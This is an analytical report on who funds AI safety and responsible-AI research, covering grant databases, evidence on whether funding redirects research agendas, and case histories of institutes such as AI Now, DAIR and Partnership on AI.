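Manifund also runs Trace, a database that combines tax filings, funders' own lists and information from recipients. *Announcing Trace* reported that it covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants in August 2026, and by November it had reached $3.5 billion. Trace is the most convenient place to look up a grant, but Manifund says it uses AI to assign most of the cause labels and guesses totals for funds that don't report their giving. For example, Manifund estimates that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since it began, but can itemise only 9% of that.

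Grants often take months to appear in public records. By November, Coefficient's public list for its main AI fund showed 75 grants in 2026, worth $241 million. The list omitted three grants that Coefficient had announced: $160 million for the research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians. Together, these were worth about as much as all the listed grants. Records of older grants also change. Manifund found that the 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) thought the 2025 figures were too sensitive to reporting dates to support any conclusion about trends.

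Berger wrote in 2025 that Coefficient's database generally left out grants the organization directed for other donors, partly to avoid taking credit for other people's giving.

Multi-year grants distort the yearly totals even when the records are complete. Coefficient's grants to Epoch and Redwood come to at least $138 million, all counted in 2026. Counted in equal yearly instalments, they would add only about $58 million to that year's total. Counting them all at once could also make funding appear to collapse in 2027, while both organisations are still spending the money.

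The difference between commitments and payments may also explain why some of Coefficient's totals seem inconsistent. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Berger expected Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, but Coefficient says it will commit more than that to AI alone, plus over $150 million to biosecurity. Berger might have been counting payments rather than commitments, or using an older forecast.

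Anonymous gifts are harder to trace. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor in 2021, about twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent on AI safety the next year. Grants from donor-advised funds are also hard to trace, because the charity reporting them doesn't have to name the donor who recommended them. A private foundation's grants are easier to trace. McGovern's annual tax return, for instance, gives details of its grants.

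Political spending is often missing from lists of charitable grants. Advocacy arms set up as social welfare organisations can lobby more freely than charities, but their donors get no charitable tax deduction. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, but it isn't in Manifund's table.

Some support doesn't come as grants. Coefficient and Good Ventures have begun investing in AI and biosecurity companies, and by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial stake in companies their policy grants might affect. According to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, for safety and security research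 in the UK. How much that adds to the field depends partly on what researchers would otherwise have paid for it.

The largest omission may be safety research inside AI companies. The 2023 overview estimated this spending at $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the likely size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The team sizes were guesses, and the companies have since grown much larger. At the overview's estimate of $600,000 per employee for OpenAI and Anthropic, a team of 100 would cost $60 million a year, as much as Longview gave to AI safety in 2025.

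## Studies of whether money redirects research and advocacy

Coefficient Giving pays for most philanthropic work on AI safety, so it could have a large influence on what the field studies. We can't determine whether it does from its share of the money. Nor can we from the field's agreement with it, since funders seek out people who already agree with them. Researchers studying biomedical science and the history of civil rights have seriously tried to separate funders' influence from existing agreement. The AI studies below mostly describe who has taken money from whom and who works with whom.

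### How funding can change an agenda

The simplest way for funders to change a field is to choose whom to fund, which can work even if nobody changes their mind. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the tobacco industry did this deliberately through a research council that cigarette companies set up in the 1950s. Most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. A scientist funded to study the basic biology of cancer could do honest work and still help the companies, because that scientist wasn't studying cigarettes.

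Funders can also name a topic in a call for proposals, pay for the first years of people's careers, or hold workshops where researchers meet collaborators and learn which problems others take seriously. Applicants may guess what the funder wants and drop other ideas. This guessing is the hardest form of influence to detect, because nobody gives an instruction and the dropped ideas never appear in a grant database.

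Each route calls for a different comparison:

| Route | What would point to influence rather than existing agreement |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to fund | Similar applicants who narrowly miss out do less of the work, or leave the field |
| Writing calls for proposals | Researchers move towards the topic after the call, and were not already doing so |
| Paying for careers | Students who narrowly miss a fellowship go into other fields |
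| Convening people | People invited by lottery take up the topic more often than people who lost the lottery |
| Applicants guessing | Applicants propose different work when they hear different accounts of the funder's interests |

Almost all of these comparisons need information about people who didn't get the money or the invitation. Public grant lists leave them out.

### What it takes to move a scientist

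Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get biomedical researchers to change topic. The US National Institutes of Health lets many scientists propose their own projects, but it also runs competitions on narrow subjects, such as paediatric brain tumours. In the competitions Myers studied, the agency typically set aside $2 million to $3 million.

For each competition, Myers combined data on how much money it offered, how closely a scientist's earlier work matched the topic, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists apply for unfamiliar topics only when much more money is on offer, the extra money roughly indicates what changing topic costs them.

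Writing for a general audience in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) said that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, much more than any common type of NIH grant provides. An earlier version of Myers's study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The two estimates are hard to compare because they use different scales, but both suggest that small changes are expensive.

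The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that familiarity with the topic mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers inferred the $4 million from which grants scientists applied for, not from an experiment that offered them that sum to switch. The study also has more direct evidence on what happens after a grant, which comes from the way the NIH funds research. Panels of scientists in one specialism judge the applications, but institutes that each cover a disease area pay for them. Two equally good applications can therefore have different chances of success if one institute has a tighter budget.

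Myers found that competition winners published more than losers and that the winners' papers were closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Evidence from Sweden is less clear. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared the research topics of funded applicants, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied, before and after each call from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than the scientists who hadn't applied, but rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as funded ones.

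One explanation is that writing a proposal influences what applicants work on, because they read about the topic, find collaborators and come up with ideas they don't want to waste. In that case, a foundation could redirect people it never funds. Another is that the scientists who applied were already moving towards the topic, so the call changed nothing. Mancuso and Broström say they haven't definitively separated these possibilities.

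I would expect AI researchers to be cheaper to move than biomedical ones, since many are young and few need a specialised laboratory.

 

The general lesson probably applies to AI, though the $4 million figure shouldn't be carried over. The 37 teams in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme received an average of about $190,000, which seems too little to draw an established professor far from familiar work. Most of the money presumably went to people who were already interested or could switch easily. If so, a foundation that wants to change what a field studies may get more for its money by funding students who haven't specialised yet.

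### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

A historical dispute about civil rights shows in more detail how a funder and a grantee negotiated. In 1922, Charles Garland, a young heir, put about $1 million into a foundation for radical causes. Its early grants helped the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) campaign against lynching. By the 1930s the NAACP was concentrating on unequal and segregated schools, a campaign that led to the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

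In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis argued that the Garland Fund caused the NAACP to shift its focus from racial violence to education. Francis calls this "movement capture", meaning that private funders use their money to influence the decisions of organisations that need it. The evidence comes from both organisations' archives, including the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Francis sorted the subjects discussed into labour, education, voting and racial violence. Racial violence got the most attention every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply.

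The fund had changed its rules shortly before. At first it responded to applications, and Garland had told the board not to use grants to control anyone's policy. In May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and decided to support only projects that its members or committees sponsored. A plan that October proposed about $300,000 for civil rights work, including $10,000 for work against lynching, the smallest item in the budget. In 1930 the board voted six to five to approve a version that offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing.

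Letters from that spring show the NAACP's Walter White struggling to work out what the fund's treasurer wanted. He eventually sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and added, "I have no pride of authorship".

Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, reads the history differently. Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, summarises the exchange between the two scholars and says Witt thinks the NAACP's leaders also steered the fund's money towards an agenda they already had. Two of those leaders had shown an interest in schooling years before the 1930 grant. W.E.B. Du Bois had applied to the fund for money to study Southern schools, and James Weldon Johnson had argued in 1924 that better schooling would help Black workers take their place in the labour movement. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*,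 is sympathetic to Witt's account and places the school cases within a wider effort to change labour, education and democracy.

Johnson's role complicates both readings. He led the NAACP and was also the only Black member of the fund's board, so it isn't always clear whether an idea came from the NAACP or the fund. He supported spending on schools, but in a 1924 report to the fund he listed it last of five recommendations and put the campaign against lynching first.

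The letters are good evidence that the treasurer shaped the proposal. The board minutes are weaker evidence that the NAACP's priorities changed, because an organisation with new money for school lawsuits would naturally spend more meetings discussing schools. The NAACP also had other reasons to change its focus. According to Witt, its leaders believed that their newspaper campaign had sharply reduced lynchings by the mid-1920s. The final narrowing from four issues to one came after the stock-market crash had shrunk the grant, when the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided there was only enough money to pursue the school cases properly.

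The archives support a moderate version of Francis's argument. The fund decided what it would pay for, and the NAACP, which was short of money, adapted its proposal to fit. We can't tell whether the NAACP would have turned to schools anyway.

The fund paid barely $30,000 for the litigation campaign, about 3% of its total spending. Yet the campaign lasted for decades, whereas the NIH's grant winners drifted back within five years. This is probably because the Garland money helped build a legal department, whose staff had the skills and motive to carry on. Grants that create organisations may therefore have longer effects than grants for projects, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule. Historians also tend to study cases in which the funder seems to have mattered. The Niskanen Center paired an interview of Francis with one about philanthropy and farm-worker organising, but two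 such cases aren't enough to tell how often funders matter.

### Company money and AI ethics

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, the best-known study of funding in AI ethics, covers money from technology companies rather than foundations, and its data end in 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and recorded whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

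| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The 58% that people quote, the last figure in the table, is 19 out of 33 professors and excludes 16 whose funding was unknown. With those 16 included, 39% had a confirmed grant, and the true share could be as high as 71%. The study included any professor with at least one paper on ethics and counted a single award at any point in a career as funding.

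Others tend to repeat the figure without these limits. *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology*, a student report by Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), gives it as the share of AI ethics faculty at these universities who have received company money, and does not mention the unknown cases. Abdalla and Abdalla went beyond their own data when they wrote that 58% "are looking to Big Tech for money", since some of the grants may have been years old.

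A broader measure, which includes past jobs, internships and funding for graduate study, raises the share to 32 out of 33, or 97%. This measure would count a professor whose only tie was one summer internship as a student.

The table also shows that professors with an ethics paper were no more likely to have had company funding than AI professors in general, so it is hard to argue from these figures that companies singled out ethicists. The companies may just have been funding AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics.

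Abdalla and Abdalla show financial ties but not their effects, because they didn't test whether the 19 funded professors wrote different things from the 14 unfunded ones, or changed topic after getting a grant. They say they can't prove that companies intended to influence anyone, but they argue that influence needs no intention, because researchers who want grants will adjust their work to suit funders. That argument is plausible, and it applies to foundations too.

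### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that AI safety and responsible AI researchers largely work separately, as we might expect if foundations with different concerns fund the two groups. They started with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and about 9% both.

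Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out people with only one paper. By their measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. A few people and papers accounted for most of the links between the two camps, with 5% of papers responsible for more than 85% of them. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 91%.

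Individual researchers are less divided than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had both safety and ethics keywords in their papers. The labels depend on which words Roytburg and Miller chose, so a safety researcher who mentions "fairness" in passing could count as mixed.

The study contains no funding data, so it can't test whether money caused the split. Researchers in the two fields have different training and methods, and often mean different things by "harm", so they might have split even with a single funder or none. Roytburg and Miller report the complaint that work on extreme risks takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, but they don't test whether it is true.

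Adding funders to their map would be a useful next step. Many papers name their funders in the acknowledgments, so someone could check whether researchers began working with a funder's other grantees before or after receiving a grant.

### A better test

None of these studies isolates the effect of foundation money on what AI researchers study. A foundation could measure that effect by adding a lottery to an ordinary call for proposals. It would fund the best applications, reject the worst, and draw lots among those in the middle. Since only chance would decide who won the draw, a later difference between the winners' and losers' research would be good evidence of the grants' effect. The foundation would need to follow both groups for more than five years to see whether the effect faded, as it did at the NIH.

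Someone would also have to classify the research without knowing who had won funding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) shows that classifying research by topic is feasible on a small scale. It sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that 39% were about improving human feedback and none were about risks from interactions between AI systems. Tracking company research in this way would also help to show whether a foundation's grantees were following the foundation or the industry.

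The main difficulty is sample size. By a rough calculation, a lottery with 100 winners and 100 losers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund had listed only 75 grants for 2026 by November. Few of those would have been borderline, so several funders would probably have to combine their results over several years.

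Awarding grants by lottery would not measure the influence of the call for proposals, because the losing applicants would have read it too. A foundation could measure that influence by listing six topics it considers equally worthwhile, picking three at random for this year's calls, and comparing how research on all six develops. To study how applicants guess what it wants to fund, it could ask them what they would do with unrestricted money before telling them its priorities, then compare their answers with their proposals.

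When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, some grantees had received their money and others were still waiting, for reasons that may have had little to do with their research. Comparing what the two groups did next could be a cheaper but less controlled test of how much the grants mattered, provided that other funders didn't quickly replace the missing money.

Lotteries would be much harder to use for advocacy, because there are few organisations and each has its own strategy. Drafts, minutes and letters are more promising. Francis could follow the 1930 negotiations because the papers of both the NAACP and the Garland Fund are in public collections. AI funders and their grantees could agree to release their emails about proposals after ten or twenty years.

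## Responsible AI institutes and their funders: case histories

Francis could read the letters between the NAACP and the Garland Fund. The closest equivalent in responsible AI is the record of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which began in 2017. The foundation that managed its money commissioned an evaluation as the fund closed, and a former researcher at one of the fund's main grantees published some internal emails. For most other institutes, the record consists of grant announcements, which give the sum and purpose of each grant but not what the institute would have done without the money.

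### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

Two technology fortunes supplied about three-quarters of the fund. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta promised $1 million each. These sums total $27 million, but in their evaluation, Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) count $26 million raised and leave out Pallotta.

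The fund's founding institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, also had a say in who else got money. Omidyar Network announced at the launch that the three largest donors and the two institutions would form a governing board to distribute awards. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* names eight principals: three from the donors, four from MIT and Harvard, and one from outside, the law professor Danielle Citron. According to the same page, the fund wasn't planning an open call for applications.

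It eventually held one, in 2019, for projects on AI and the news. The evaluation's figures show how small it was:

| How the fund chose | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two founding institutions | 5 | $14.48m | 62% |
| Grants found through the director's and the institutions' contacts | 29 | $8.09m | 35% |
| Open call | 7 | $0.75m | 3% |

Other parts of Harvard received about $1.3 million more, so Harvard and MIT together got roughly two-thirds of the money. Universities overall got 80%, and advocacy organisations got 5%. The fund wanted a "Silicon Valley mindset", which meant deciding quickly and with little formal process. That is a reasonable way to start in a new field, but it favours people the decision-makers already know.

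The first $7.6 million, described in MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, went mainly to work on the quality of news and information, criminal justice, and self-driving cars. Donors and grantees sat on the same board, so it's hard to say which of them picked these topics. At least the self-driving car topic seems to have come from the grantees, and the donors largely chose it when they chose the Media Lab. The lab had already built Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, and had collected 2.5 million responses.

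The clearest effect of the fund's money came from a much smaller grant. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) received $500,000 and hired a policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano. The branch says he did work it couldn't otherwise have done, and credits this extra capacity with helping it win local bans on government use of face surveillance, eight of them by the evaluation's count. Some of the Massachusetts towns might have acted without the grant, since San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley passed similar bans in 2019 and the fund's grantees include no comparable campaign in California.

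Other grants helped create institutions. The fund gave $166,714 to a small annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which grew into one of the field's main conferences. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, received $750,000 in seed money and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant. Both might have found other backers, but they outlasted the fund, much as the NAACP's legal department outlasted the Garland money.

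Etulain and colleagues found that ten of the 39 grantees could link their work to a specific change in policy or company practice, while seven reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes. These findings rest mostly on the grantees' own accounts. Of the 30 people interviewed, 25 were grantees, and only eight of 37 organisations answered the survey. Nobody had written down a theory of how the fund's grants would lead to change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct what it had been trying to achieve.

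### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame was a graduate researcher for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director. Ochigame left in August 2019, just after Ito apologised for taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) that academic talk of "ethical AI", which Ito had done much to promote, served a campaign by technology companies to avoid legal limits on their products.

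According to this argument, a government can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban a technology. Companies are happy with voluntary principles and can live with adjustments, and large ones may even prefer mild rules because they can afford the compliance staff. But they oppose a ban. On this view, research on making facial recognition fairer helps the companies because it moves the debate from whether the police should have the technology to how accurate it should be.

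Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind founded in 2016. The Media Lab was a member. In November 2018 the partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement about a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of risk scores, which are software estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their research that courts shouldn't use such scores to decide whom to jail before trial. The partnership's draft statement set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly.

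The researchers objected and urged Ito to quit the partnership. One suggested giving the money the lab was spending on it to groups doing more substantial work. Ito agreed with much of the criticism and told a hedge-fund billionaire that the partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed in. The final statement did add that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

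These emails are good evidence that the partnership softened its academic members' position, and that Ito knew it. They are weaker evidence of a commercial motive because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the partnership's major companies sold pretrial risk tools. The case against the fund is more circumstantial. Its first director had led public policy on AI at Google, Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and companies often cited research the fund had helped pay for. Ochigame's broadest claim, that most well-funded work on ethical AI matches the industry's agenda, is not based on a count of that work.

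Neither Ito nor Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had co-chaired the partnership, answered The Intercept's requests for comment, and no detailed public reply seems to have followed. (Omidyar, one of the fund's two largest donors, also funds The Intercept, so he was paying for both the ethics and the criticism.)

The fund's record provides a partial defence. *Ethics and Governance of AI at Berkman Klein* (2019), published two months before Ochigame's article, reports that the Berkman Klein Center warned Massachusetts legislators that risk scores can easily lead to discrimination. Ochigame's own opposition to the scores grew out of research at the Media Lab, the fund's other founding institution. The Massachusetts ACLU used the fund's money to campaign for bans, which Ochigame thought the industry wanted to prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received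 $235,000 and argued successfully in court that defendants should be able to examine the DNA software used against them.

But those last two grants made up only about 3% of the fund's spending. Some of the rest fits Ochigame's description well. An Oxford team's research on fairness led Amazon to add bias tests to its machine-learning service, a technical adjustment that doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI. The Berkman Klein Center also held closed-door meetings with nearly a dozen companies about their ethical problems. The meetings may have been useful, but they depended on staying on good terms with the companies. The fund didn't exclude research and advocacy that companies disliked, but it's harder to tell whether it shifted the field towards milder work. Sorting the 256 publications that the evaluators list according to whether they support voluntary principles, technical adjustments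 or restrictions could help answer that.

Harcourt (2026), who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, offers a more general answer to accusations of "ethics-washing", or using talk of ethics to avoid real change. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt argues that exposing superficial ethics isn't enough, because criticism of AI can also hide people's own responsibility for the values that AI systems embody. That may be right, but a field can share this responsibility and still need to know who pays its researchers.

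### AI Now

The AI Now Institute began at New York University in 2017 with money from both companies and foundations. According to The Intercept, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind all contributed, and one of the founders worked at Microsoft. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund gave $662,000. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* also records $1.5 million in 2017 from Luminate, another Omidyar organisation. (It lists the grant twice, so the true figure may be $3 million.)

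AI Now used the fund's grant to study bias, data collection and healthcare, and to work on algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency examines the likely effects of an automated system. Canada's government then proposed requiring such assessments for its own systems. AI Now was taking company money at the time, so its history is evidence that such money doesn't always produce research that companies like. The money may still have affected its research, because nobody knows which projects AI Now avoided.

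The AI Now Institute became independent in mid-2022 and no longer accepts money from corporate donors. It says that it doesn't let funders dictate its research areas or findings, and that "in general" its grants are not earmarked for specific projects. Two recent grants do have stated subjects. MacArthur gave $2 million for work on national security and AI, and Humanity AI gave $500,000 for research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government.

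MacArthur described its grant as helping to "scale" work that AI Now was already doing, which suggests the foundation was expanding part of the programme rather than creating it. Expansion can still change an institute's priorities, because new staff bring their own plans and the director has to keep raising money for their salaries. A better measure of MacArthur's influence would be how much staff time AI Now shifted to national security after the grant, and which subjects got less as a result.

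An institute that refuses corporate donors can still be funded by fortunes made in technology. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative watchdog, AI Now's funders in June 2024 were the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Luminate. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, co-founded the last two.

### The Distributed AI Research Institute

Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after being forced out of Google. DAIR was therefore separate from companies from the start, as AI Now later became. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists Ford, MacArthur, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center as funders. SiliconANGLE (2021) adds the Rockefeller Foundation as a fifth contributor to the $3.7 million in funding. Rockefeller's share was probably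 small, since the only grant to DAIR in Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) was just under $200,000, about 5% of the total.

Gebru was wary of foundations as well as companies. In an article quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021), she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy", so speaking up could antagonise a potential funder. She told Communications of the ACM that DAIR didn't want to "start catering to a specific group of funders" and was looking for its own sources of revenue.

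DAIR intended to reduce its dependence on foundations by earning money from AI ethics consulting, perhaps including audits of algorithms. This might create a worse problem, because a company that hires an ethics consultant usually has a product the institute might criticise, while a foundation rarely does. Gebru said that DAIR had no concrete plans yet and would first work out which services fitted its mission.

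One of DAIR's first projects used aerial images to study how apartheid still affects land use in South Africa. In one poor, densely populated region, most vacant land became housing for the wealthy between 2011 and 2017. In their statements at the launch, the funders mentioned bias, accountability and affected communities, but nothing this specific, so the institute seems to have chosen the subject itself. The foundations can fairly take credit for DAIR's existence and for letting Gebru continue her research outside a corporation.

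DAIR's staff also make this case to donors. In *AI Ethics Are in Danger. Funding Independent Research Could Help*, Baker and Hanna call for organisations that are free of corporate profit motives and that pay the communities they work with. Such organisations still need funders, and DAIR's funding is less varied than a list of its grants would suggest. Three of its original backers, Ford, MacArthur and Kapor, later helped to start Humanity AI, which gave DAIR another $500,000 in 2026.

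### Partnership on AI

Partnership on AI, by contrast, made companies members. It aimed for equal numbers of corporate and other representatives, so that companies would have to listen to their critics. The risk is that the critics lend the companies credibility and get little in return. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 for roughly this reason, writing that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now had also received $200,000 from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, but its complaint carries more weight than most because it had tried to influence companies as a member.

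Humanity AI nevertheless gave the partnership $500,000, the same amount it gave AI Now and DAIR. The grant's stated purpose was to provide a meeting ground for academics, civil society, industry and the media. The partnership was set up to be exactly that, so the grant is little evidence that foundations changed its programme. Foundations may have kept the partnership from relying more on companies, but that depends on who else was willing to pay.

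One coalition funds both an institute that refuses company money and a body that companies founded, which is slightly odd. The foundations may have been hedging, since nobody knows whether pressure from outside or negotiation from inside works better. They may also have disagreed about this and compromised by funding both.

### From the 2023 pledge to Humanity AI

Since 2023, foundations interested in responsible AI have increasingly announced their funding together. That year, ten foundations pledged $200 million to limit AI's harm to civil, human and workers' rights and to security, develop global standards, and promote responsible uses in health, climate and education. These purposes were so broad that almost any grant involving AI could have counted towards the pledge. MacArthur said the foundations were already investing the money, so the pledge seems closer to a joint statement about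 separate budgets than to the single fund implied by the headline of The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Six of the ten founded Humanity AI in October 2025: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel joined them. Lumina's work on higher education and Mellon's on the arts and humanities help explain the coalition's range. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing developers' influence over how AI evolves.

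The $500 million averages $10 million a year from each foundation over five years. Each member agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Security is a broad category, and the MacArthur Foundation's examples include driverless cars and automated decisions about loans.

The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* describes its first "aligned" grants, which the foundation makes itself alongside the pooled fund. They included $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. The first pooled grants followed on 12 May 2026, when Omidyar Network published *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Only $8 million of that $18 million had recipients, and the other $10 million was for a later open call.

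According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations received $500,000 each. They included AI Now, DAIR, Partnership on AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations and TechEquity, which campaigns on the tech industry's economic effects. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme led by the research institute Data & Society. It will begin with discussions in public libraries about how people want their communities to use AI.

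A grantee may appear to have several independent funders when some of them belong to the same coalition. Three organisations received both MacArthur's aligned grants and pooled grants:

| Organisation | MacArthur's aligned grant | Pooled grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | $500,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,500,000 |
| AI Now | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Pulitzer Center | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

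Four of the eight organisations in MacArthur's set had already received grants from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, although MacArthur wasn't among that fund's donors. These four may be the best groups available. But early grants also give an organisation the staff and reputation that attract later ones, so choices a few well-connected people made in 2017 may still affect who gets funded.

The $18 million pooled so far is less than 4% of the $500 million total. Unless the pooled fund grows a great deal, Humanity AI will mostly be a set of foundations making their own decisions under a shared name. Applicants then won't have to please a single committee, but the coalition's effect will be hard to measure because much of the aligned money might have gone to similar work anyway.

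### Do communities set the agenda?

Humanity AI opened its $10 million funding call in September 2026. In the announcement, executive director Beth Goldberg called it an invitation to communities living with AI's consequences "to set the agenda" (Humanity AI, 2026). The coalition wants the people most affected by a technology to define a project's goals, shape its approach and drive the work. It also hopes to hear from people who haven't thought of themselves as having a role in AI.

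Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Humanity AI tries to pay at the start so that small groups don't have to wait. At those sizes, the money would support between 10 and 133 projects. Individuals can apply through a sponsoring charity. Applicants don't have to use AI, and can ask for money to oppose it, for instance by challenging surveillance of workers.

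But the coalition chose the eligible subjects, which are education, labour and the economy, and arts and culture. It left out democracy and security. Warehouse workers could apply to fight an automated scheduling system, but a neighbourhood group wanting to investigate automated loan decisions would probably have to describe this as a labour or economic issue. The face-surveillance campaign in Massachusetts, the best-documented success of the 2017 fund, might not have qualified.

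Some of the subjects also assume a conclusion. The labour category is for ensuring that AI enhances workers rather than replacing them. Many workers would agree with that aim, but others might prefer to let machines take over dangerous jobs and bargain for a share of the savings. The call also excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools, spread particular tools, or do research without community action. A group of older people who mainly wanted to learn to use a chatbot safely would therefore have trouble getting a grant.

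When a project relies on AI models, the coalition gives priority to open-source and open-weight ones. A community can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and adapt it, without depending on a company's prices or terms. This argument is sensible and fits the aim of letting communities control their own technology. But it is the funders' argument, and a school that chose a closed model because it was cheaper to maintain or better in its students' languages would lose priority.

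It would be fairer to say that communities can set their own goals within the foundations' agenda. With only $10 million to spend, the foundations had to narrow the call somewhat, and a call with no limits would have wasted many applicants' time. The process is also much more open than that of the 2017 fund. Humanity AI is using an open call to award more than half of the pooled money it has announced, compared with 3% of the 2017 fund's money.

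Grantees may also have influenced funders. DAIR described itself as "community-rooted" in 2021, nearly five years before its funders advertised for "community-led" work. Such language is common enough that this could be a coincidence. But if the foundations did take the idea from groups they had supported, the funders' influence does not explain every resemblance between a funding call and its grantees.

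### The Camp gift and university programmes

A donor can affect a university's research without choosing individual projects. In January 2026 the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) announced a €5 million gift from Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, for a responsible AI programme. The gift funds PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and interns to work on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability.

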